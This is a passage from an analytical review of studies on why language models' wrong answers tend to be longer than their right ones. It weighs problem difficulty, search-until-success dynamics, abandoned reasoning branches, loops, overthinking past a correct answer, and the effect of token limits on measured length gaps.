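Part of this is arithmetic, since accuracy has almost no room to vary with length if a model gets a question right 98% of the time. The peak on partly solvable questions also needs careful reading, because the scale is centered on the correct responses. If correct responses cluster around a typical length while wrong ones are scattered, accuracy will be highest near the center, even if steering a response toward that length would not improve it.

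### Coding agents seem to show the opposite

Research on coding agents appears to contradict this. A coding agent is a language model with software that lets it read files, edit code and run tests, and researchers usually measure the length of its attempts in steps instead of tokens. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) compared three agents on two sets of real software bugs and found that failed attempts took 12.6% to 82.5% more steps than successful ones. The comparison pooled all the bugs, so difficulty could explain some or all of the difference.

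Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, set out to control for it. They analyzed 9,374 attempts by 19 agents at the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bugs from 12 Python projects. They made two comparisons:

| Held fixed | Allowed to vary | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | The task | Failures were longer for all 19 agents, by 14.0% to 111.9% |
| The task | The agent | Successes were longer on 63% of contested tasks, averaging 44.0 steps against 39.6 for failures |

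"Contested" here refers to the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't, whereas in the mathematics studies it refers to questions that a single model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong.

Mehtiyev and Assunção find that the link between length and failure reverses once difficulty is controlled, and conclude that the original link was due to confounding. The reversal does not establish this, because their comparison within tasks is itself confounded by differences between agents. For example, a careful agent might take 50 steps when it succeeds and 60 when it fails, while a hasty one takes 20 and 30. On a task that only the careful agent solves, the success takes 50 steps and the failure 30, so the success is longer even though each agent takes more steps when it fails.

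The 19 agents differ in roughly this way. Those that spent more steps reading code before their first edit solved more tasks (a correlation of 0.68), and agents mostly kept the same habits whether the fix was large or small. An agent running Claude 3 Opus typically started editing at once and solved 15% of tasks. The agents running Claude Opus 4.5 solved more than 78%, and one of them waited until about the ninth step to start editing. Mehtiyev and Assunção acknowledge that other differences between the agents confound this comparison.

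So the result doesn't contradict the mathematics studies, which compare a model with itself. An equivalent test would run one agent many times on one task, but this dataset has only one run of each agent on each task. The result still gives good reason to doubt that the first comparison measures how failure affects length. Every agent took more steps on tasks that fewer agents solved, so each agent's failures come disproportionately from tasks that take longer anyway.

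### How much of the gap is difficulty

Yi and colleagues' gap of 5,541 tokens is close in size to the pooled gaps that Fatemi and colleagues found for the same 1.5B model, 6,807 tokens on AIME and 8,001 on MATH500. But difficulty accounts for more than the difference between them, which is perhaps a fifth to a third of the pooled gap. This is because a question's own gap counts in the formula in proportion to p(1 − p), which is zero for any question the model always gets right or always gets wrong, and many questions are of this kind.

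Counts from Su and colleagues allow a rough estimate. Of 7,500 MATH questions, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B got 3,489 right every time and 889 wrong every time, leaving 3,122 contested. With those proportions, length gaps within questions can contribute at most about half their size to the pooled gap, whatever the accuracies on the contested questions. For DeepScaleR, with 1,424 contested questions, the limit is about a third.

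If Yi and colleagues' 5,541 tokens also applied to MATH500, they would therefore contribute at most about 2,700 of the 8,001. The other two-thirds would come from differences between questions. The exact fraction is unreliable because this estimate combines three studies with different token limits and problem sets, but difficulty's share is clearly much larger than the simple subtraction suggests.

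Not all of that two-thirds is due to difficulty, though, because L, the mean length on a question, includes the failures. If failures are long for any reason, a question with many of them will have a high L even if it doesn't take more working to solve. The evidence that difficulty itself lengthens responses comes from correct ones, such as DeepScaleR's increase from 1,691 to 2,833 tokens. In Fatemi and colleagues' results, the 1.5B model's correct responses were also about twice as long on AIME as on MATH500.

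Difficulty probably explains a large part, quite possibly most, of the length gap between right and wrong answers when a broad benchmark's questions are pooled. But it can't explain the thousands of tokens that separate right and wrong answers to the same question.

### Why a long response to the same question is more likely to be wrong

Ballon and colleagues offer two possible explanations for their results. Writing more may itself lead a model into error, since a longer chain of reasoning has more places for a mistake, or models may reason for longer on problems they can't solve. Comparing attempts at the same question doesn't settle which is right, because the reasoning can still go differently from one attempt to the next.

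For example, the wrong response to the question about the prime factor of 2019⁸ + 1 was long because a division error led the model to reject the correct answer and keep trying larger primes. A poor choice of method could also make an attempt both longer and less likely to succeed.

There is also a selection effect, because a model tends to stop once it settles on an answer. Attempts that go well finish early, so those still running at 10,000 tokens are disproportionately the ones going badly. Accuracy will be lower among them even if the extra tokens make no difference or help.

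Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, tracked the answer a model would give if stopped at different points. They separated how much of the change in accuracy, as the token budget grows, comes from attempts changing their answers and how much comes from changes in which attempts are still running. In six reasoning models from three families, on MATH-500 and OlympiadBench, the declines in accuracy came from changes in which attempts were still running. Those attempts kept their answers or improved them.

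This also weakens some causal claims in the earlier studies. Su and colleagues found that R1-Distill answered about 10% of questions correctly in its second-longest response and wrongly in its longest, and took this as a sign that too much reasoning can spoil a correct answer. But the longest response is a separate attempt, not a continuation of the second-longest, and may never have been heading toward the right answer.

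Feng and colleagues drew 64 responses to each problem on the 2025 AIME and kept only the shortest, which raised accuracy for most models. They call this causal evidence because they intervened in which response to submit, but they didn't change the length of any response. The result therefore shows only that length is useful for predicting errors, which the correlation had already established. In the same study, the share of steps spent on abandoned approaches predicted errors better than length did.

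A better test is to vary how much a model reasons and measure its accuracy. *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical benchmarks, tested OpenAI's gpt-oss models at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Higher settings generally produced more tokens and better results, and *Medmarks* rejects the idea that more thinking leads to more wrong answers. Moving o3-mini from medium to high effort likewise raised its accuracy by about 4% in Ballon and colleagues' tests, but used at least twice as many reasoning tokens. Within each setting, longer responses were still less accurate.

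On *Oolong*, a higher reasoning effort setting improved GPT-5-nano's results on shorter inputs but made little difference beyond 64,000 tokens. At 256,000 tokens, the high setting did slightly worse than the low one. These results don't isolate the effect of reasoning length, because an effort setting may change how a model reasons as well as how much.

He and colleagues intervened in the other direction by training Qwen3-1.7B with a reward for correct answers minus a penalty for length. Responses became shorter, and accuracy rose on a notable share of the partly solvable questions. This improvement is consistent with excess length causing errors, but it can't be credited to brevity because the reward also favored correct answers, and training for correctness alone can raise accuracy.

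Continuing too long does cause some errors. Zhou and colleagues examined 379 points at which R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B had a correct answer on MATH-500, chosen without regard to how the attempt ended. Letting the model continue lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 5.2), and a few problems accounted for most of the loss. In Fatemi and colleagues' tests, the same model got 17% of its MATH-500 responses wrong, so a loss of this size could explain only a minority of its errors. In most of the other errors, the model had probably not reached a correct answer that further reasoning could undo.

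## What a failing response spends its tokens on

A model's wrong responses can be thousands of tokens longer than its right ones, even when the question is the same. The simplest explanation is that the model keeps searching until it finds an answer.

### Stopping on success

An invented example shows how large this effect can be on its own. Suppose a model tries one approach after another, each taking 2,000 tokens and having the same chance q of reaching the right answer. The model stops as soon as an approach passes its check. After ten failures, it submits a wrong guess.

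A failure then always takes ten approaches, or 20,000 tokens. A success takes k approaches when the first k − 1 fail and the next one works, which has probability q(1 − q)ᵏ⁻¹. Averaging k over the successes alone gives

approaches per success = 1/q − 10(1 − q)¹⁰ / [1 − (1 − q)¹⁰]

The first term, 1/q, is the average number of approaches for a model that never gives up. The second term corrects for the searches that would have needed more than ten. At q = 20% the result is 5 − 1.2 = 3.8, and at q = 5% it is 20 − 14.9 = 5.1.

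| Chance per approach | Accuracy | Approaches per success | C | W | W / C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | 2.0 | 4,000 | 20,000 | 5.0 |
| 20% | 89.3% | 3.8 | 7,600 | 20,000 | 2.6 |
| 5% | 40.1% | 5.1 | 10,200 | 20,000 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 9.6% | 5.4 | 10,800 | 20,000 | 1.8 |

The ratio shrinks on harder questions because successes get longer, while failures are already at their maximum length. When q is tiny, a success is about equally likely to come at any of the ten approaches, so it takes 5.5 on average and the ratio falls to its minimum of 1.8. The small Qwen model that Fatemi and colleagues tested also had a lower ratio on AIME than on the easier MATH500. The match is only loose because real benchmarks mix questions of very different difficulty.

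Extra tokens do no harm in this example. At q = 20%, a limit of five approaches would halve the length of failing responses but reduce accuracy from 89% to 67%.

The example assumes that approaches are independent, equally long and equally promising, and that the model gives up at a fixed point. Most importantly, it assumes that the model recognizes a right answer and never accepts a wrong one. Suppose instead that each approach has a 20% chance of producing the right answer and another 20% chance of producing a wrong answer that the model accepts. Accepted right and wrong answers then arrive equally early, and almost no search reaches the tenth approach. Successes average about 4,880 tokens and failures 5,060, so the gap nearly disappears. This may explain GPT-5's short failures on KAIO.

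In the original example, failure causes length. Length could also cause failure, or something going wrong early on could cause both. The content of the responses gives some evidence on each possibility.

### Problems where the model can check its answer

The recognition assumption is unusually realistic for HorizonMath, a benchmark of 113 mathematics problems introduced in *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026). Ten of the problems have known solutions, and the rest were unsolved. Most of the 113 ask for an exact formula for a number, which the prompt gives to at most five significant figures. A model can therefore calculate the value of a candidate formula and check whether it matches.

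Two responses by DeepSeek V4 Pro closely resemble the invented search. In one, the model derived ln 3 / (24π²), calculated it as roughly 0.00464, saw that this matched the given value and submitted it. In the other, it tried one combination of special functions after another for the volume of a knot, and none matched. It then wrote in its reasoning, "I'm going to fail. But I must output something", and guessed.

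Wrong responses were longer on average for all seven models whose averages the researchers give:

| Model | Problems solved | Right responses | Wrong responses, all problems | Wrong responses, ten problems with known solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol Max | 13 | 18,400 | 39,900 | – |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 8 | 30,100 | 40,300 | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3 | 24,700 | 63,000 | 79,100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 43,800 | 82,400 | 101,700 |
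| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 | 16,300 | 23,100 | 31,300 |
| GLM 5.1 | 2 | 18,200 | 62,100 | 65,600 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 43,500 | 59,200 | 60,900 |

These models are much newer than the ones behind most measurements of the gap. Nearly all the failures are on unsolved problems, so difficulty affects the overall comparison. In the last column, which reduces that effect, failures are 1.4 to 3.6 times as long as successes. But the averages for successes come from very few cases, and for Kimi K2.6 from just one.

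Wang, Motwani and colleagues also compare two responses by GLM 5.1, an open model, to different problems that they judge to be similarly difficult. The correct response used 13,776 tokens and the wrong one 53,593, nearly four times as many. The wrong response spent a larger share of its tokens on exploring new approaches and on errors, and a smaller share on verification.

To see whether this holds more widely, they sorted the open models' reasoning into six activities: initial planning, exploration, pursuing a path, backtracking, finding errors and verification. Correct responses spent a greater share of their reasoning on planning and verification, and wrong ones spent more on exploration. These shares are rough, because there were only one to three correct responses per model. But individual failures differ. One wrong response by DeepSeek V4 Pro ran to 94,254 tokens, and most of its extra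 length over a correct response came from pursuing a path, with little from exploration or checking. The model seems to have spent more of it on long calculations than on new ideas.

Some models' failed responses were shorter on the hardest problems. DeepSeek V4 Pro's fell from 79,100 tokens on problems with known solutions to 54,800 on the hardest unsolved ones, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 101,700 to 73,900. Kimi K2.6's grew slightly. All three open models also changed strategy more often as problems got harder, with GLM 5.1 going from 1.04 switches per 1,000 tokens to 3.00. Wang, Motwani and colleagues suggest that models abandon each path sooner on hard problems. If so, failures don't have a fixed length, unlike those in the invented search, and a model may give up earliest on the problems it is least able to solve.

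### Abandoned branches

Another way to study the search is to measure how much of it the model throws away. Feng and colleagues define the failed-step fraction as

failed-step fraction = steps in abandoned branches / all steps

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its own reasoning switched off, turned each response's reasoning into a graph in Graphviz, a text format for diagrams. Each node is a step, and Claude gave the steps of abandoned attempts their own color. Claude did not have the reference answers. The label doesn't depend on whether a step is correct, so a response that follows a single mistaken line to a wrong answer can have a failed-step fraction of zero.

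Among responses to the same question, those with a lower fraction were more often correct. This held for all ten models on both mathematics and science. Neither length nor the share of text spent reviewing earlier steps tracked correctness as consistently, and for Claude 3.7 on mathematics, more review went with *higher* accuracy.

Feng and colleagues also used the failed-step fraction to choose among 64 responses to each question. Submitting the response with the lowest fraction raised accuracy on the 2025 AIME by roughly 5–13% over a random choice, and it generally worked better than submitting the shortest. Like their test of length, this shows only that the fraction predicts errors. The invented search would give a similar result even though its failed approaches do no harm, because a success on the third approach has a fraction of about two-thirds and a failure has a fraction of 1.

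Their other experiment does change the reasoning. They took 80 wrong responses by DeepSeek-R1 and 160 by gpt-oss-120B and found the first and last abandoned branch in each. They cut the response off after the branch and had the model continue from there eight times. They then repeated this with the branch deleted, and with a short summary in its place. The percentages below are the shares of continuations that reached the right answer:

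| Model | Branch | Kept | Deleted | Summarized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | First | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Last | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| gpt-oss-120B | First | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| gpt-oss-120B | Last | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Deleting the branch raised accuracy by 8 to 14 percentage points. This is some of the best evidence that at least one kind of length can cause failure. The model had already dropped the approach, yet leaving the text in its context still made success less likely. In three of the four rows, a summary worked almost as well as deletion, which suggests the harm comes mostly from the long text of the attempt and less from the information that it failed.

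The effect may be smaller than it looks, though. All 240 responses had ended in wrong answers, so any stretch of them is more likely than usual to contain something harmful. Deleting an equally long stretch of ordinary reasoning might also have helped, but the experiment didn't include that comparison. Even with the abandoned branch deleted, 64% to 76% of continuations still failed, so abandoned branches can't be the main reason these responses went wrong.

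*The Shape of Overthinking* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) is a larger study of when models change course. It covers 6,000 responses from Qwen3-8B, 100 to each of 60 AIME problems. The same model, with reasoning switched off, then scored every line for backtracking, which means retracting a conclusion, redoing a step or dropping an approach.

Backtracking is common in successful responses too. On the 2024 problems, at least 77% of correct responses and 98% of wrong ones contained moderate or severe backtracking. They differed more in how the backtracks clustered: wrong responses averaged about 3.9 bursts, in which backtracks follow each other within 500 words, while correct ones averaged about 1.2. Lines in the last 5% of a response were nearly six times as likely to be backtracks if the response was wrong.

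That last comparison matches responses by relative position, so the greater length of wrong responses can't explain the difference. But it doesn't show that late backtracking lowers accuracy. A model that has found its answer usually ends the response by confirming it and writing it up, while a model that is failing may still be searching. The study also pools all 60 problems, so some of the difference is probably due to problem difficulty.

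### "Wait", "alternatively" and "maybe"

Wang, Zhu and colleagues also looked for signs of searching in the wording of responses. They counted hedges, such as "perhaps", "maybe" and "might", and what they call thinking markers, such as "wait", "alternatively" and "hmm". In two distilled DeepSeek models, both kinds of word were more frequent in wrong responses than in right responses to the same question, even after adjusting for length. Failing responses therefore express more doubt and change direction more often per token, in addition to being longer.

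It is less clear how well these words predict errors. A simple classifier that used them to predict correctness reached F1 scores of 0.75 and 0.86 on the two models. F1 combines the share of responses labeled correct that are correct with the share of correct responses that get that label. If 75% of responses are correct, labeling every response correct scores 0.86, so the classifier's scores mean little without the models' accuracies.

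*Know When to Stop* (2026), a paper on reducing unnecessary reasoning, cites a finding that the word "alternatively" is 4.1 to 4.3 times as common in the Nemotron models' incorrect reasoning as in their correct reasoning. If this is a count per response, much of the difference may be due to wrong responses being longer.

Words like "wait" and "but" also don't reliably mark a change of mind. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) divides reasoning at the point where the model's answer becomes settled. In three models, these two words were among the most frequent markers at the start of sentences both before and after that point. Some of the apparent doubt in a long response is therefore just a habit of phrasing.

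Hedging in the final answer is also a weak sign that the answer is wrong. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found hedges in 24.7% of models' wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. About three-quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge, which is a reason to doubt that models usually detect their own errors. The study doesn't cover long mathematical reasoning, where a model has more opportunity to check its work.

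### Loops

In some failing responses, the model stops searching and repeats itself. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) counts a response as looping if one short passage appears in it at least 20 times. On AIME problems, the 1.5B distilled Qwen model looped in 76% of responses at low temperature and the 32B version in 37%. Looping was more common on harder problems. At temperature zero, another small model, OpenThinker3-1.5B, looped on 51% of attempts at the hardest problems and 13% at the easiest.

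Part of the proposed explanation is that a model may repeat itself when it hasn't learned to recognize the right next step. Suppose that at some point in its training data, the next step makes progress 70% of the time and restates a known fact 30% of the time. A model that can't tell the right step from four others splits the 70% evenly among the five, giving each 14%. Restating the fact still has 30%, so at temperature zero the model always chooses it. Each repetition then makes another more likely, because models tend to continue a pattern already in the text.

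Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) found in *Circular Reasoning* that just before a model loops, it typically reaches an impasse where it can neither solve the problem nor stop. It uses "But" and "Wait" unusually often and restates the same ideas in different words, and then begins to repeat itself exactly. This order suggests that failure usually comes first and the extra length follows, although a loop also removes any chance of recovering.

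Loops probably account for a small part of the length gap at normal settings. They largely disappear at higher temperatures, but the OpenThinker models still wrote much longer responses there than QwQ-32B, the model that generated their training data. In Duan and colleagues' tests on the 2025 AIME, no open reasoning model looped on more than three of the 30 problems, and the 7B distilled Qwen model looped on two. That model gets about 60% of these problems wrong, so looped responses would be roughly a tenth of its failures, and among the longest. On HorizonMath, Wang, Motwani and colleagues found loops in 1% or less of the responses by DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.1 and Kimi K2.6.

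### Reasoning past a right answer

A model can also find the right answer, carry on and end up with a wrong one, though this can't happen in the invented search. Continuing past a right answer is the clearest way for length to cause failure, because the response would have been shorter and correct if it had stopped there.

In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) call this harmful overthinking, as distinct from verbose overthinking, where the model carries on but keeps the right answer. To detect the harmful kind, they cut a response off after every line, add a sentence saying that the model has suddenly got the answer, and have the model fill in a final answer. They count the response as harmful overthinking if any of these forced answers is right but its own final answer is wrong.

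| Model | Benchmark | Final answer right | Right at some point, wrong at the end | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | GPQA | 55.8% | 22.1% | 22.1% |
| Qwen3 | AIME 2025 | 58.3% | 33.3% | 8.3% |
| InternS1 | GPQA | 64.4% | 20.3% | 15.3% |
| InternS1 | AIME 2025 | 38.9% | 33.3% | 27.8% |

By this measure, between half and four-fifths of the wrong responses contained the right answer at some point before the end. Taken at face value, this result would mean that reasoning for too long is the main cause of error in these models.

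The figures are better read as an upper limit, because Qwen3's responses on GPQA average about 125 lines and each line gives the forced answer another chance to be right. The questions have four options, so a model that switches between them will sometimes land on the right one by luck. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) used a similar method and found about three brief changes of answer per response on multiple-choice and numerical questions, each soon reversed.

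Caldarella and colleagues reply that luck should matter most on multiple-choice questions. But on benchmarks with images, they found harmful overthinking in 24% of free-form cases and 11% of multiple-choice ones. Luck is also a poor explanation for the AIME results, since the answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999. Memory might explain some of the AIME results, because Qwen3 got 25% of the problems right before writing any reasoning.

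Another problem with blaming length for all these errors is that stopping at the first right answer requires knowing which answer is right. Caldarella and colleagues tried a rule that a model could follow without knowing this, stopping once the forced answer had stayed the same for several lines. On the image benchmarks, waiting for five unchanged lines cut the average response from 17.2 lines to 8.9, but it lowered accuracy from 66.5% to 64.3% and raised harmful overthinking from 10.1% to 18.4%. Some responses evidently leave the right answer and later return to it, and the rule cut them off in between.

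This fits with Zhou, Rong and Lin's much smaller estimate that continuing past a correct answer lowers accuracy by 3.6 percentage points. Unlike them, Caldarella and colleagues use hindsight to pick the right moment to stop. The smaller figure is the better guide to how much the extra reasoning lowers accuracy, though it comes from one small model on fairly easy problems.

Models sometimes reach a right answer and then abandon it. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) examines 80 cases in which the 32B distilled DeepSeek model went from right to wrong on AIME as its token budget grew. In 54 of them, the model explicitly rejected the correct answer. On one counting problem, it had 220 after 4,000 tokens, then raised the possibility that it had overcounted and changed the answer to 198. In another ten cases the output degraded, and in the remaining 16 the reasoning took a different path.

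### When something goes wrong early

The third possibility is that an early mistake makes a response both long and wrong. Pipis and colleagues describe a clear case in which OpenThinker3-1.5B had to count the eight-digit numbers that use each digit from 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. The model made an error in the test for divisibility by 11, reached a contradiction and started again. It then repeated the error and reached the same contradiction several more times. The model kept writing because the error had led it to a contradiction, so the extra length didn't cause the original error.

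It is hard to say how common such cases are. Feng and colleagues found little or no correlation, in any model, between how early a response first abandons a step and whether it fails. In Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi's data, the first moderate backtrack came earlier in correct responses, at about 2,500 words versus 3,500 in wrong ones on the 2024 problems. So an early false start isn't a bad sign in itself. But these results don't rule out early mistakes as a cause, because a mistake leads to an abandoned step only if the model detects it. The first backtrack could come later in wrong responses because the model builds on an early error, perhaps for 10,000 tokens, instead of correcting it at once.

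A response may also go wrong before the reasoning starts. In *The First Impression Problem*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) had models guess the answer to each question 64 times without reasoning. They then split the questions by how far these guesses were from the answer the model reached after reasoning. When the guesses were further away, reasoning was 21% to 43% longer across three models and three of their benchmarks.

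On the tasks examined most closely, the model took about the same time to reach its first answer whether its guess was close to the correct answer or far from it. The extra length came afterwards, when it went back over that answer. Harder questions are therefore less likely to explain the difference in length.

To test whether the question itself kept prompting the same guess, the researchers removed it from the prompt once the 14B distilled Qwen model reached a first answer. On the 2024 AIME, the average response fell from 10,796 tokens to 7,706, a reduction equal to 53.5% of what the model had been writing after its first answer. Accuracy rose from 63.3% to 66.7%, a difference of one problem in 30. On a set of logic puzzles, reasoning after the first answer fell by a third, and accuracy rose from 27.2% to 29.3%.

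A misleading first guess therefore seems to cause a lot of extra reasoning but few errors, so it is a weak candidate for a cause of both length and failure, at least in this model. An undetected mistake in the reasoning itself is a better candidate, but the evidence for it is mostly individual examples. Testing it would mean correcting the first real error in many failing responses and measuring how much shorter and more accurate the continuations become.

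## What the token limit does to the measured gap

A token limit changes the length gap in two ways. It adds long responses to the wrong group, since truncated responses normally count as wrong, and it cuts off their recorded length. In the notation of Jiang and colleagues,

recorded length = min(natural length, token limit)

where the natural length is the number of tokens at which the model would have stopped by itself.

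### Raising the limit from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens

Suppose a model gives 100 responses, which would end as follows if nothing stopped them:

| Responses | Natural length | Natural ending | With a limit of 8,000 | With a limit of 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 3,000 | Right | Right | Right |
| 4 | 12,000 | Right | Truncated | Right |
| 10 | 5,000 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| 18 | 20,000 | Wrong | Truncated | Wrong |
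| 8 | No end | None | Truncated | Truncated |

If truncated responses count as wrong, the two evaluations give these results:

| | Limit of 8,000 | Limit of 32,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 64% |
| Truncated responses | 30% | 8% |
| Correct length C | 3,000 | 3,563 |
| Wrong length W | 7,250 | 18,500 |
| W / C | 2.4 | 5.2 |
| Mean output length M | 4,700 | 8,940 |

The higher limit raises C by only 19%, because it adds just four long responses to sixty short ones. It raises W by 155% and M by 90%, and the ratio more than doubles, although the model is the same.

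The eight responses that never end would keep raising W as the limit increased. Doubling the limit again to 64,000 would raise W to about 25,600 without changing any answers. A response stuck in a loop may have no natural length to measure.

W is a lower bound on how long the responses in the wrong group would have run without the limit. But raising the limit can lower W, because some truncated responses may turn out to be right and leave the group. Suppose all 30 truncated responses in the example would have reached the right answer at 12,000 tokens. Without a limit, C would be 6,000 and W would be 5,000, so right responses would be longer. With the 8,000-token limit, wrong responses would still measure 2.4 times as long, so a tight enough limit can create the whole gap.

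In Su and colleagues' results on MATH, wrong responses averaged over 6,000 tokens under a limit of about 8,000, so many were probably truncated. The averages alone can't rule out that truncation accounts for the entire difference in length between wrong and correct responses. It would if about 70% of R1-Distill's wrong responses, or about 66% of DeepScaleR's, hit the limit and the rest were as short as that model's correct ones.

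### How many truncated responses would have been right

At very low token limits, most apparent failures are due to the limit. Verma ran Qwen3-8B on 512 GSM8K questions with limits of 256 and 1,024 tokens. Raising the limit corrected 197 wrong results and made no right ones wrong. Verma's accuracies on the full test set imply that the limit caused at least 86% of the apparent failures at 256 tokens.

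Raising a token limit that is already high can add almost no correct answers. In *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool*, Chen (2026) sampled 30 responses to each MATH500 problem from each of three models, with a limit of 65,536 tokens. Two were NVIDIA reasoning models, Nemotron Nano 9B v2 and Nemotron Super 49B v1.5, and the third was Llama-3.3-70B, which doesn't have a reasoning mode. Halving the limit would have lost only two of Nano's 14,420 correct answers and five of Super's 14,413. Of the 31 responses that reached the full limit, 25 ended in exact repetition.

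*Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) raised its token limit from 1,024 to 5,120, and truncation fell from 9.6% to 3.2%. The set of problems it selected by difficulty changed no more than it did between two runs with the same limit, so letting more responses finish had little effect on which problems looked hard.

No single limit is high enough for every model and task. In the coding tests of *GVS5H* (2026), Qwen3.8-27B reached a limit of 128,000 tokens in 150 of 500 responses. Claude Fable 5 reached it in three, and two GPT-5.6 models never did. The same limit therefore shortens some models' recorded failures far more than others'.

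### The gap among finished responses

If truncation explained the whole gap, right and wrong responses that finished on their own would be about equally long. Chen's data show that they aren't. Only nine of Nano's 580 wrong responses and 16 of Super's 587 hit the limit, too few to move the medians much:

| Model | Median correct length | Median wrong length |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Nano 9B v2 | 1,833 | 9,924 |
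| Nemotron Super 49B v1.5 | 2,184 | 12,265 |

The averages also show that truncation accounts for only a small part of the gap. Chen's token totals imply that Nano's correct responses averaged about 2,700 tokens and its wrong ones about 11,700. Without the truncated responses, the wrong ones still average about 10,800 tokens, four times as many as the correct ones. Super's ratio is also about four after the same adjustment. These figures pool easy and hard problems, so they don't show how much longer wrong responses are than correct ones to the same question.

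Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, reached a similar conclusion with a wider range of models. They plotted the number of right and wrong responses at each length on six mathematics benchmarks, mostly with a limit of 32,768 tokens. Responses near 32,000 tokens were almost always wrong, as one would expect if most had reached the limit before finishing. But longer responses were also wrong more often well below the limit, especially beyond 10,000 tokens.

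The trend held for models trained by reinforcement learning and, less strongly, for those trained to imitate examples of reasoning. The benchmarks range from MATH500 to the 2025 AIME, so differences in difficulty probably explain much of it. Truncation can't explain the trend among responses that finished.

Jiang and colleagues estimated the rates at which unfinished responses ended in right and wrong answers at each length, for ten model configurations on MATH. The rate of right answers rose early and then fell in every configuration. For the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models and Gemma4-31B, the rate of wrong answers eventually exceeded the rate of right ones, so responses that finished late were more likely to be wrong than right.

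That crossover didn't occur for Qwen3.5, Qwen3.6 or Gemma4-26B. These stronger models wrote longer responses, and most of their failures were responses cut off at the 4,096-token limit. Truncation could therefore account for much of any gap measured for them at that limit. Testing whether their finished responses follow the usual pattern would require a higher limit.

### Doubling a 32K limit

In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) trained small models with several methods and length-penalty strengths to get versions with different average response lengths. Accuracy often rose with average length up to a peak, then leveled off or fell. On the 2024 AIME, for example, the best length-penalized version of Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens per response, while a version without a penalty scored 19.5% with more than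 12,000.

To check whether truncation caused the decline, they evaluated the versions of R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with a limit of 64K tokens instead of 32K. Accuracy still fell at long average lengths. Truncation rates stayed similar, so most responses that ran past 32K evidently ran past 64K too.

So the decline wasn't due to responses that needed only a slightly higher token limit. Responses that never finish could still contribute, because they lower accuracy at both limits and the versions that write most may have more of them. Nohara and colleagues attribute the decline to answers becoming more scattered, because the most common answer to each problem was right more often as length increased. But a truncated response with no answer might also register as scatter in their measure.

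They compare versions of a model with different average response lengths, not right and wrong responses from one version, so their results are only indirect evidence about the length gap. The more direct implication for W is that raising the limit from 32K to 64K can add up to 32K tokens to each truncated failure while turning few of them into correct answers.

### How a lower limit can look like compression

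In the invented example, lowering the limit from 32,000 to 8,000 tokens reduces the mean output length by 47% and accuracy by four percentage points. The model hasn't learned to reason more briefly, and the 60 short correct responses are exactly as long as before, yet these figures would look like a good result in a compression paper.

Even C, the mean length of correct responses, falls by 16% because the lower limit excludes the four longest. Because of this composition effect, comparisons still need to use the same token limit when they report correct length separately.

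Chen measured the effect on real responses by applying lower limits to text the models had already generated:

| Model | New limit | Correct answers lost | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Nano 9B v2 | 16,384 | 0.51% | 2.8% |
| Nemotron Nano 9B v2 | 8,192 | 4.64% | 11.6% |
| Nemotron Super 49B v1.5 | 16,384 | 1.19% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Super 49B v1.5 | 8,192 | 7.33% | 16.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 8,192 | 0.01% | 5.4% |

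These savings are modest because MATH500 is easy for the two reasoning models and few of their responses are very long. But they are large enough that a difference as small as the 3% Chen, Zhou and Hu reported means little unless both models had the same token limit.

Comparing a new result with a published one is therefore risky. Hochlehnert and colleagues list the settings that developers of open reasoning models used for the 2024 AIME. Most allowed 32,768 tokens, but a few allowed only about 3,000.

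Using the same limit doesn't solve everything, because training can change how many responses reach it. On a set of reasoning problems with a 32K limit, the reinforcement learning in *GlyphBench* reduced a model's mean output length from about 12,100 tokens to 7,700, or by 36%. Truncation fell from 22.55% to 6.54%. If t is the share of truncated responses and B is the limit, the mean length of the finished responses is

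(M − tB) / (1 − t)

With B at 32,768, this gives about 6,100 tokens before training and 5,900 after. Almost all of the apparent compression came from fewer responses reaching the limit. The token saving is real and useful, but finished responses were hardly any shorter on average. Some individual responses may still have become shorter, since the finished group after training probably includes attempts at problems the model previously failed to finish.

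A shared limit can also hide compression. If training shortens a response from 60,000 tokens to 30,000, an evaluation with a limit of 32,768 records an 8% reduction instead of 50%.

### What to report beside a length figure

Any average length should be reported with the token limit and the truncation rate for each model and benchmark. A reader can then calculate the average length of finished responses as above, but that average isn't a substitute for W because it leaves out the longest failures. In the invented example, finished wrong responses average 5,000 tokens with a limit of 8,000, but W rises to 18,500 when the limit is 32,000.

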